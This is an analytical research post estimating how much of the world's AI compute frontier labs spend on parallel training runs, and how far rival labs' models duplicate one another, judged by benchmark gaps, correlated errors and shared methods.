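The two studies' forecasts were similar for models above the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI's median forecast was 10 models by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. The forecasts differed more for near-frontier models. Working back from 11 in 2030 at Epoch AI's growth rate of 11% a year gives about 7 in 2026 (own calculation), half of Kumar and Manning's figure. Neither forecast fits the recorded counts well. The later list has 16 near-frontier models for 2022, 5 for 2023, 24 for 2024 and 4 for the first nine months of 2025.

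Both studies seem to have predicted far too many models above 10^26 FLOP. Even counting GPT-4.5, only four models have public estimates above that threshold, all from 2025. Kumar and Manning's median prediction was 7 for 2025 and 24 for the end of 2026. Epoch AI's was 10 for 2025 and about 30 for the end of 2026, or about 10 in its conservative scenario.

Undisclosed models could close part of the gap, but reaching 24 would require an average of four from each of five developers. Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 stayed below 10^26 FLOP makes that unlikely for at least Anthropic. The low ends of the forecasts are easier to defend. When Kumar and Manning put nine times as much weight on the slower growth rate, their interval for the end of 2026 was 8 to 31. Four undisclosed models would be enough to reach 8, and Nesov already suspects that Anthropic has more than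 one.

The forecasts did much better at the lower threshold. One version of Kumar and Manning's forecast had a median of 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024 and 42 a year later. Epoch AI's list had 21 by the end of 2024 and 33 by the middle of 2025. The 2024 figure is a weak test because Kumar and Manning chose that year's largest model share to match a known model, but the 2025 figure was a real prediction. Epoch AI also tested its method on past data. Across four thresholds, its predictions missed by an average of 5 models two years ahead and 8.5 models five years ahead. These tests extrapolated training compute directly, so they were least informative about a break in that trend.

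Such a break is the most likely reason for the errors. If the largest run had kept growing at its past rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would now be well behind the frontier, and many more labs could do one.

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, labs instead put much of their compute into experiments to find better training methods before committing to a long and expensive run. Grok 4 illustrates the risk of putting that compute into a larger run. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Investment can therefore keep rising while the largest run stays the same size, and neither forecast allowed for that.

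The error for 2025 has a different cause. The allocation law was about right, but the assumed largest model share was too low. That year's largest run was about twice the size assumed in the simplified calculation, but xAI accounted for most of the known compute. With Grok 4 as the largest run and a share of 41%, the formula gives 4 models above 10^26 FLOP (own calculation), which matches the number of models with public estimates above that threshold. If the missing estimates for Google and OpenAI turn out to be large, the true share was lower than 41% and the match is partly luck.

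There are too few estimates for 2026, the most recent year, to calculate a share. If Grok 4 is still the largest run and four other developers have each used between 1 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the five largest runs would total between 1.8 and 3.4 times the largest (own calculation). Most Claude models stayed under 1 × 10^26 FLOP, and 3 × 10^26 is Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0. The true multiple could be lower if one lab has an undisclosed run far larger than Grok 4's, or higher if more than five developers have caught up, as happened in 2024.

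## How much of world AI compute the parallel runs use

Even five simultaneous near-frontier runs would use only a small part of the world's AI chips. We can estimate that share by starting with all the world's AI chips and narrowing down to those a single lab uses for its final training runs.

### Chips sold, running and owned

Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100e that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025 were running. This assumes that chips are first used one quarter after they are sold. A two-quarter delay lowers the estimate to about 12 million. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks. But chip makers can record a sale before the cloud company has the hardware, and overheating racks delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 chips for months in early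 2025. One quarter is a reasonable middle value, though nobody has detailed data on the delay.

According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of this compute. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about 25%. Ownership is a poor guide to who trains frontier models, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, while Google rents many of its own to other companies and uses others for products such as search and advertising.

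Epoch AI therefore also estimates how much compute the largest labs use, whoever owns the chips. The table gives its figures for the end of 2025.

| Lab | Median (million H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own disclosure of electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chip stock and a guess at the lab's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's estimate of its electrical power |
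| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chip stock and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Known data centres |
| Sum of medians | 6.13 | | |

### Inferring the size of a fleet

The estimate for OpenAI is among the firmest. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into 1.74 million H100e by assuming that OpenAI's purchases each year matched the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. The mix matters because an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and networking, while a GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but has 2.5 times the computing speed, so a newer fleet provides more H100e per gigawatt. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 and got a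 close result, 1.64 million H100e. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method 384,000.

Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI widens the range of its estimate because OpenAI is not a neutral source on a competitor. About half of that power probably went to Trainium2, an Amazon chip that does less computing per watt than Nvidia's latest chips.

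Anthropic's spending is hard to reconcile with the memo. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, but the power figures imply a fleet nearly three-quarters the size of OpenAI's. Scaling by spending instead would give Anthropic about 730,000 H100e (own calculation), below Epoch AI's whole interval. The higher, power-based figure is still more believable, because a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic was renting many other chips from Amazon and Google. Its spending may also have risen late in the year.

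Google's and Meta's total chip stocks are fairly well known, but the shares their AI labs use are not. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Its chief financial officer has said that around half of its machine-learning compute serves the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind and its models use 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running and needed many of them to recommend posts and advertisements. Epoch AI assigns roughly half of Meta's running compute to its frontier lab, a split it describes as "vibe-sy", and adds about 90,000 rented H100e.

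SpaceXAI is the easiest of the five to estimate. Its two Colossus sites held about 554,000 H100e, and Epoch AI adds about 61,000 for rented and smaller sites, for a total of about 615,000. The median in the documentation is slightly higher, at 635,000, but the difference is too small to matter here.

### The labs' shares of world compute

These estimates give three ratios (own calculation):

five labs ÷ all running chips = 6.13 ÷ 16 = 38%

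OpenAI ÷ all running chips = 1.74 ÷ 16 = 11%

five labs ÷ OpenAI = 6.13 ÷ 1.74 = 3.5

The last of these is a pooling ratio, which is the compute that a forecast might treat as a single stock divided by the compute that the leading developer has for the same purpose. The ratio would be 9.2 for a forecast that pooled all the world's running chips.

If the errors in Epoch AI's estimates for the five labs are independent, the labs together probably had between 5.2 and 7.5 million H100e, or 33% to 47% of running chips (own calculation). A longer delay before chips come online would cut the world total to 12 million H100e, but the labs' share would rise by less than this cut alone implies, because Google and Meta would also have fewer chips running. If the running share of their fleets is at the low end of Epoch AI's ranges, the five labs would have about 47% (own calculation). These estimates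 fit Epoch AI's conclusion in May 2026 that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

The ratio of 3.5 does not depend on the world total, which makes it more reliable. Moving one lab at a time to either end of its interval gives a ratio between 2.8 and 3.9 (own calculation). The lowest value comes from putting DeepMind at 2.55 million H100e, which would make it the leader instead of OpenAI. The five labs together also had 3.5 times as much compute as the leader a year earlier, when their total was only about 1.5 million H100e and the leader, by Epoch AI's medians, was DeepMind.

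An inconsistency in Epoch AI's count slightly affects the ratio. The count includes the chips that cloud companies use to serve Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for them, but probably leaves out those that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's. Including Microsoft's might add up to 25% to OpenAI's total and would lower the ratio to 3.0 (own calculation). These chips serve customers, so including them would not change the amount of compute used for research or training.

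### Chinese labs

Epoch AI's estimates of use do not yet cover Chinese labs. Its ownership data show that Chinese companies had just over 5% of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e, excluding smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Smuggling is probably too small to change this share much. Epoch AI cites an estimate that somewhat over 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled in 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of compute has gone to China since 2022, based on where chips ended up.

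If China had 5% to 10% of the world's running AI compute, that was 0.8 to 1.6 million H100e, assuming the same delay before chips start running as elsewhere. Several labs share this with the country's cloud, shopping and video companies. Dean (2025) guessed in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, that only about a fifth of China's AI compute went to developing general-purpose AI in late 2024. Even if that share had risen to half by the end of 2025, Chinese labs would add at most 0.8 million H100e. Adding that much would raise the frontier labs' share of running chips from 38% to 43%, and their combined compute from 3.5 to 4.0 times OpenAI's (own calculation).

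### Growth in 2026

The labs' fleets have grown a great deal since the end of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 total. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In May, Epoch AI estimated from outside forecasts of the two companies' power capacity that their computing power would grow about fourfold during 2026. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100e by the end of the year and Anthropic about 4.8 million.

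The world's stock of AI compute is growing more slowly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, about 42 million H100e would be running at the end of 2026, and OpenAI would have 17% of them and Anthropic 11%. If OpenAI's compute and the world's both grew threefold instead, OpenAI's share would stay at 11% (own calculation).

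Some of the growth is only chips moving between rivals. Since May 2026, SpaceX has rented Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and it has agreed to rent Google a similar amount from October. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI still had about 1.1 million H100e for its own use in mid-2026.

### Research, inference and final runs

OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, so it had about 900,000 H100e available for R&D at the end of the year. The R&D share was higher in 2024, at 74% of compute spending. Anthropic's reported spending implies an R&D share of about 60% for 2025.

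Google publishes no such split, but Epoch AI infers from the accounts of its parent company, Alphabet, that DeepMind used something like 1 million H100e for R&D. In 2025, Alphabet spent $16.8 billion on a category that consists mostly of shared AI R&D. OpenAI spent $19 billion on all its R&D, but Google's own chips probably cost less than half as much per hour as rented Nvidia ones. The evidence is weak, since Alphabet's category also covers salaries, legal costs and philanthropy. If Meta and SpaceXAI used half their chips for R&D, the five labs used about 3.4 million H100e for R&D, or 21% of the world's running chips (own calculation). If all five used half their chips for R&D, as OpenAI did, the share is 19%.

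Only a minority of this goes to final training runs. The estimate of about a tenth for OpenAI in 2024 depends heavily on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give a cost of about $390 million, most of the roughly $480 million for all final runs. The low values together give $130 million for GPT-4.5 and the high values give $1.2 billion, or 3% to 24% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending (own calculation). Final runs would therefore remain a minority even if all the high values were correct.

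The shares at MiniMax and Z.ai, 23% and 12%, are a limited guide to the shares at the largest labs. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which methods work, so it should need fewer experiments and have more of its compute left for final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. If the argument is right, a tenth is a better guess for a frontier lab than a quarter.

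The table applies OpenAI's proportions to all five labs, with shares of the world's running chips in brackets (own calculation).

| Use at the end of 2025 | Five labs (H100e) | OpenAI alone (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 6.1 million (38%) | 1.74 million (11%) |
| R&D, at half of the total | 3.1 million (19%) | 0.87 million (5.4%) |
| Final training runs, at a tenth of R&D | 0.31 million (1.9%) | 0.09 million (0.5%) |

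With MiniMax's proportion of final runs, the five labs' share at the bottom of the table would be 4.3%.

### Working up from the runs

The size of the training runs provides a separate check. The world's running chips roughly tripled during 2025, from about 5 million H100e to 16 million, which makes the average for the year about 10 million. If that many chips had spent the whole year on training at 40% utilisation, they would have performed:

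10^7 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds = 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP

Five runs of 10^26 FLOP each would use 0.4% of this, and five runs of 5 × 10^26, the estimated size of Grok 4, would use 2% (own calculation). Models released in 2025, up to September, that have public compute estimates total about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, or 1%. These are shares of chip time. The runs probably made up a larger share of the operations the world's chips actually performed, perhaps twice as large, because other work uses chips less fully.

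The two methods give results of the same order of magnitude, but the estimate based on chips is near or above the top of the range based on runs. This is probably because labs' fleets have grown much faster than their largest runs since 2024, when OpenAI's final runs took a tenth of its R&D spending. OpenAI's fleet averaged about 900,000 H100e over 2025, assuming steady growth. If half of that went to R&D and a tenth of the R&D share went to final runs, those chips would perform 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. The highest public estimate for any OpenAI model is 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, for GPT-4.5. A run that size would have used less than 4% of OpenAI's R&D compute for 2025 (own calculation). Many smaller runs or undisclosed ones could account for the difference, but final runs probably used less than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year.

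SpaceXAI, at the other extreme, had the smallest fleet of the five but trained the largest known model. Training it took about 11% of the lab's computing power for the year (own calculation). The size of a lab's fleet is evidently a poor predictor of the size of its largest run.

Training has probably taken an even smaller share in 2026. According to Kaplan, most of the year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. That is what about 8,000 H100e can do in a year, and Anthropic's fleet at the start of the year was more than 100 times that size. If the world's stock of AI compute grew 2.6-fold during 2026, five runs of 1 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP each would use between 0.15% and 0.7% of the year's compute (own calculation).

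### Forecasts with much larger training shares

Some forecasts assume that training takes a much larger share of compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assume that 40% of compute goes to training released models. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, the share is about 90%. Neither figure is plausible as the share of the world's AI compute that goes to final runs, since even 40% of 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP would be enough for a hundred runs the size of Grok 4's.

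The 40% is Dean's figure for the share of one leading lab's compute that goes to training. Dean forecast that the lab would have 6% of the world's compute around early 2025, so its training would use 2.4% of the total. For OpenAI in 2024, Dean assigned 40% to training runs, 20% to generating synthetic data, 4% to research experiments and 33% to serving customers. Epoch AI's estimates for the same year imply only 7% for final training runs and 66% for all other R&D (own calculation).

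Much of this disagreement is about what counts as training. Documents OpenAI showed investors listed $3 billion for "training" in 2024, or 44% of what Epoch AI estimates the company spent on compute. That is close to Dean's figure but about six times the estimated cost of the final runs. The rest presumably paid for trial runs and unreleased models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the type and chip-hours of every workload, which would make it easier to compare labs using the same definitions.

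Dean's share also looks too high compared with the two examples Dean gives of what OpenAI could have done in 2024, which are pretraining a model on 100,000 H100s for four months and doing reinforcement learning on 100,000 for two and a half. Together these would take only 22% of a fleet that averaged 250,000 H100e over the year (own calculation). Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess. The hardware forecasts were close. Dean expected 18 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025 and an average of 1 million for the leading lab during that year, and Epoch AI's estimates are about 20 million and 0.9 million. But the labs used most of these chips for something other than one giant run. Dean expected the leading lab to finish a training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026, which is eight times the largest known.

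The 90% in *GATE*, by contrast, comes from a model in which a single planner divides all compute between training and inference to maximise the long-run value of people's consumption. The model has only these two categories, so anything resembling an experiment has to count as training. A patient planner also has reason to invest heavily in training because it lets AI take on new kinds of task, and the benefits last for years. The result is what would be best under the model's assumptions, in a world without competing labs. The nearest real equivalent is R&D's share of a lab's compute, which was about half at OpenAI in 2025.

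### Where rivalry enters the chain

At the end of 2025, the world's running AI chips had about 180 times the compute that OpenAI used for final training runs, if those runs took a tenth of its R&D compute. Rivalry between the five labs accounts for only part of that gap (own calculation).

| Step | What drops out | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| World to the five labs | AI outside the largest labs | 2.6 | 0.42 |
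| Five labs to OpenAI | Rival labs | 3.5 | 0.55 |
| OpenAI to its R&D | Inference | 2 | 0.30 |
| R&D to final runs | Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models | 10 | 1.00 |

On a logarithmic scale, rivalry accounts for about a quarter of the distance. Experiments and other research account for nearly half, or more if final runs now take less than a tenth of R&D compute. Uses of compute outside the five labs include recommendation systems, image and audio models, robotics, biology and running open-weight models. Some of that compute also belongs to smaller language-model developers, so the first step includes a little rivalry.

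The labs could be repeating one another's R&D, but inference hardly counts as repetition, because two labs that answer different customers' questions are doing different work. The other four labs' final runs took at most about 1.4% of the world's running chips when calculated from fleets, and 0.3% to 1.6% when calculated from run sizes. Even if every one of those runs were a pure copy, the duplicated training would be a very small part of world compute. The four labs' R&D as a whole took about 14% (own calculation), so whether duplication takes up a substantial part depends mostly on how far the labs repeat one another's experiments.

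## How far rival labs' models repeat one another

Outsiders can't see most of the labs' experiments, but they can test the resulting models. A rival's compute repeats the leader's only to the extent that their models do the same things. Evidence of this overlap comes from comparing what the models can do, which mistakes and answers they share, and how their developers built them.

### Gaps in ability

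Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The table lists each lab's highest score in Epoch AI's mid-2026 data. The last column shows the time between the release of the first model to reach that score and the release of the lab's own model (own calculation).

| Lab | Best model | Released in 2026 | ECI | Lag at release (months) |
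|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June | 161.0 | 1.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 155.1 | 0.5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April | 154.6 | 3.9 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | May | 153.2 | 6.0 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June | 152.7 | 6.9 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April | 151.4 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April | 149.7 | 8.5 |
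| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | April | 148.9 | 8.3 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within weeks of the frontier when they released these models. Google's top score then stayed the same while OpenAI moved six points ahead, so by the end of June Google's best model matched a level that Anthropic had first reached almost five months earlier. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Some of those changes were within one lab, as when GPT-5.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.4 Pro.

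A few points on the index can still mean a large practical difference. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the ECI, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks models can complete. If that still holds, Google's 6-point gap corresponds to more than a doubling of the time horizon. The scores also have uncertainty intervals 9 to 12 points wide.

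The gap between labs varies across newer benchmarks. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which tests agents on 122 professional tasks, the best models from Google, Moonshot, Anthropic, OpenAI and Tencent pass between 41% and 46%, a difference of six tasks that chance alone could produce. But in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of tax work, three Claude models lead with 9.2% to 10.8%, while GPT-6 Astra scores 4.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 3.2%.

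The gap between the top labs is widest on the Remote Labor Index. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues tested agents on real freelance projects, and the best agent could automate 2.5% of them. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, although the two models were only 2.4 points apart on the ECI. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

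Anthropic's top score on the benchmark rose 2.6-fold in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. At that pace, a twofold gap is a delay of only about three and a half months (own calculation). Claude Opus 5.5 also scored about 21%, so Fable 5.2 was as far ahead of another Claude model as it was of OpenAI's.

Models of similar ability can differ greatly in training compute. GPT-5 scored 150.0 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and eight months later DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.7 with about a seventh as much. Grok 4 scored only 147.1 with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A late rival can therefore reproduce a result without repeating most of the computation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score may slightly overstate its ability, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tune them more aggressively for benchmarks.

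### Shared mistakes

Two models with the same score may have answered different questions correctly. Shared mistakes are a better test of similarity than shared right answers, since any two good models will agree on most of the right answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. Across 349 mostly smaller models on another leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice.

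On the first leaderboard, which includes many proprietary models, two models from the same company agreed surprisingly little more than two from different companies, by only 2.2 percentage points after adjusting for accuracy. More accurate models also agreed with each other more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with another measure of similarity.

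The pattern also appears in much newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses, using 400 pairs with known answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At an error rate of 8%, this means that when one of them is wrong, another is wrong too about 60% of the time (own calculation). The study converts such correlations into an effective number of independent models:

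effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The three models were worth 1.4 independent ones. In the same tests, models from different providers were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with one another, at 0.42 and 0.40.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that this kind of correlation can arise simply because some questions are hard. When they accounted for question difficulty, most of the excess correlation among 72 models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But difficulty has to be inferred from the models' own failures, so if every model in the sample shares a blind spot, the method counts it as a hard question. They showed this with OpenAI's models, which looked unrelated when analysed alone but correlated once other companies'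 models were included. They conclude that the data can't show which explanation is right.

Hossain and colleagues similarly adjusted for question difficulty, using weaker open-weight models to measure it. The correlation between frontier models barely changed on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. This adjustment helps, but weak models may not reveal which questions are hard only for strong ones. The cause of the similarity matters less for measuring duplication. If two labs' models fail on the same questions, the second model doesn't help with them, whether the labs copied each other or the questions were just difficult.

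The highest correlation comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro predict the outcomes of 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Earlier research found 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but on different questions. The 0.77 figure overstates the models' similarity because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that surprises everyone adds the same error to every model.

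In some fields, rival models between them can answer many questions that the best one gets wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. The best was right on 90.5% of questions, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some other model therefore correctly answered more than four-fifths of the questions the best model missed, though a few of those answers would be lucky guesses. It is hard to tell which model to believe, however. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote was right on only 84.3% of questions.

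### Shared answers

Rival models also resemble one another when they answer requests that have no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists. Different models' responses to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, whereas responses to unrelated requests mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

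That comparison makes the models look more alike than they are, because responses to the same request share a topic and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that responses to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ. Some convergence remained, since pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs. In a new sample of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of metaphors for time included a river.

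Neither study collected human responses, so people might be nearly as repetitive. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compares models with people, but on a different task. When players tried to pick the same answer as their partner, language models matched 53% of the time and people 31%, though models may just be better at that game.

### Shared methods

A lab that solves the same problem as a rival in the same way has duplicated research as well as training. Labs keep their methods secret, so the best evidence is indirect. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted an equation of this form:

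score (on a logistic scale) = training compute + release period + company + remainder

The release-period term captures improvements that spread across the field. Between the first and last periods, these cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, or a factor of about 3.5 a year (own calculation). The company term captures a developer's lasting advantages and accounts for 14–18% of the differences in performance. The remainder, which is specific to each model, accounts for a third to a half. Among models from the same company and period, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

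The large shared term could arise because labs discover the same techniques separately, or because one lab discovers a technique and the others read about it. The regression can't distinguish these cases, and only the first involves duplicated research. The company term is also ambiguous, because Mertens and colleagues count the use of a stronger "teacher" model as a company advantage, and the teacher may belong to a rival.

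Rediscovery seems likely in the case of reasoning models. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained the model. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, with a paper describing its method. DeepSeek presumably ran some experiments to find what OpenAI already knew, although knowing that the approach worked must have helped it avoid some dead ends.

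Mertens and colleagues also found that scale explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, which suggests that secret methods matter less there. Their data end in March 2025, though, and Anthropic has since advanced the frontier with models trained on less than 10^26 FLOP, so methods probably matter more now.

### What additional attempts add

Two large training runs produced disappointing results in 2025. Meta's Llama 4 models fell short of expectations, and Grok 4 was no clear advance on much smaller models, but other labs kept moving the frontier forward. Suppose each of two labs has a 20% chance of failing. The chance that both fail is 4% if their failures are independent, and 12% if the failures have a correlation of 0.5 (own calculation). In the correlated case, the second run still helps, but it reduces the risk of total failure by only half as much as it would if the labs took unrelated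 approaches.

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested programs that separate programmers had written to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than chance would predict, as *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts. Later work found that running several versions could still be worthwhile. The same seems to be true of AI-written code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that combining models improved reliability, but less than half as much as it would if the models failed independently, and that the choice of models mattered more than the programming language or the prompt.

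Parallel attempts also improve the best result. If the 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found were pure luck, and roughly log-normal, the best of five runs would on average match a typical run with 5.4 times the compute, which is slightly more than all five runs used together. Most of the spread is surely not luck, since developers build models for different purposes and the compute estimates contain errors. If luck accounted for a tenth of the variance, the best of five would match a typical run with 1.7 times the compute (own calculation).

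Specialisation is a further benefit. The tax benchmark suggests that Anthropic's models are better at tax work than its rivals' models, and customers who need such work gain from having more than one supplier. But a specialist strength does not necessarily help the whole field advance, because rivals may be unable to copy it.

### How work spreads between labs

Papers can quickly make a secret method public. DeepSeek described R1 four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and any lab could then use the method without rediscovering it. The 3.5-fold yearly gain from shared progress is a rough upper limit on what the field learned from papers in that period, because it also includes rediscovery and all other spillover.

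A developer who starts from an open-weight model doesn't need to repeat its main training phase. According to Epoch AI, the best open models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, a gap of 8 points on the ECI. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, caution that the true gap is probably larger because leading labs do not release all of their best models. A frontier lab has little use for weights that are months behind its own, so open weights mainly help developers behind the frontier.

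Researchers who change labs can bring unpublished knowledge with them, but their effect is hard to isolate. Meta hired many researchers from rival labs in mid-2025, after Llama 4's poor reception. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which was about four months behind the frontier. A well-funded lab was therefore able to recover much of its lost ground in less than a year, but Meta also had the equivalent of around a million H100s, and some of its own staff would have improved its models anyway.

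Distillation can begin as soon as a rival's model is available to customers, and it leaves few public traces unless the developer admits to it. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public connection between the two. A common origin seems likely, though the data don't establish whether it was distillation, a shared base model or something else. DeepSeek's sevenfold saving relative to GPT-5 roughly indicates how much a follower can save from all routes combined, but some of that saving certainly came from DeepSeek's own work.

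Most of this evidence concerns followers catching up with a leader, and it is less clear whether leaders learn as much from followers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each held the top position, so each probably gets useful ideas from the other two. A lab eight months behind likely learns much more from the leaders than they learn from it.

### Racing and total investment

Economists have studied the same problem in patent races. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled firms competing for a prize that only the first inventor wins. Each firm ignores that its success would make its rivals' spending worthless, so each invests more than would be best for society. On this view, part of what labs spend on competing models is wasted, even though each lab has good reason to spend it.

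The usual reply is that there would be less investment without the race. In Loury's model, the invention arrives sooner on average when more firms compete, but each firm invests less. That weakens this argument for AI, where the size of the largest single run matters and one lab can't add a rival's run to its own. But Loury's model fits AI only loosely, because several labs can sell similar AI models at a profit and a lab that loses the lead often regains it within months. Rivalry may therefore encourage each lab to spend more. We can't check this directly because there is no comparable case with only one frontier lab.

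### The redundant share of a rival run

The error correlations allow a rough estimate of how much a second model adds. For two models, the effective number is 2 ÷ (1 + ρ). The first counts as one, so the second adds the rest, and its redundant share is:

redundant share = 2ρ ÷ (1 + ρ)

The share is zero if the models' errors are independent and 100% if they are identical (own calculation throughout).

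| Models compared | Error correlation | Redundant share of the second |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model and a small open-weight model, judging responses | 0.07 | 13% |
| Three Gemini models, judging responses | 0.42 | 59% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, judging responses | 0.56 | 72% |
| The same three, judging safety | 0.60 | 75% |
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, forecasting | 0.77 | 87% |

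These figures measure information in answers, and converting them into compute requires a large assumption. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not measure how many models people could do without. A low share doesn't make a model useful either. The small open-weight models look distinctive largely because they make many mistakes that a frontier model would not.

A reasonable estimate is that between 50% and 90% of the final run of a lab close to the frontier is redundant, with about 70% as a middle guess. The lower end allows for differences that judging tasks don't capture, such as those in tax work and freelance projects. The upper end is close to the forecasting result, which is probably inflated. Complete duplication is hard to reconcile with the Colombian law test, in which other models often answered correctly where the best model failed.

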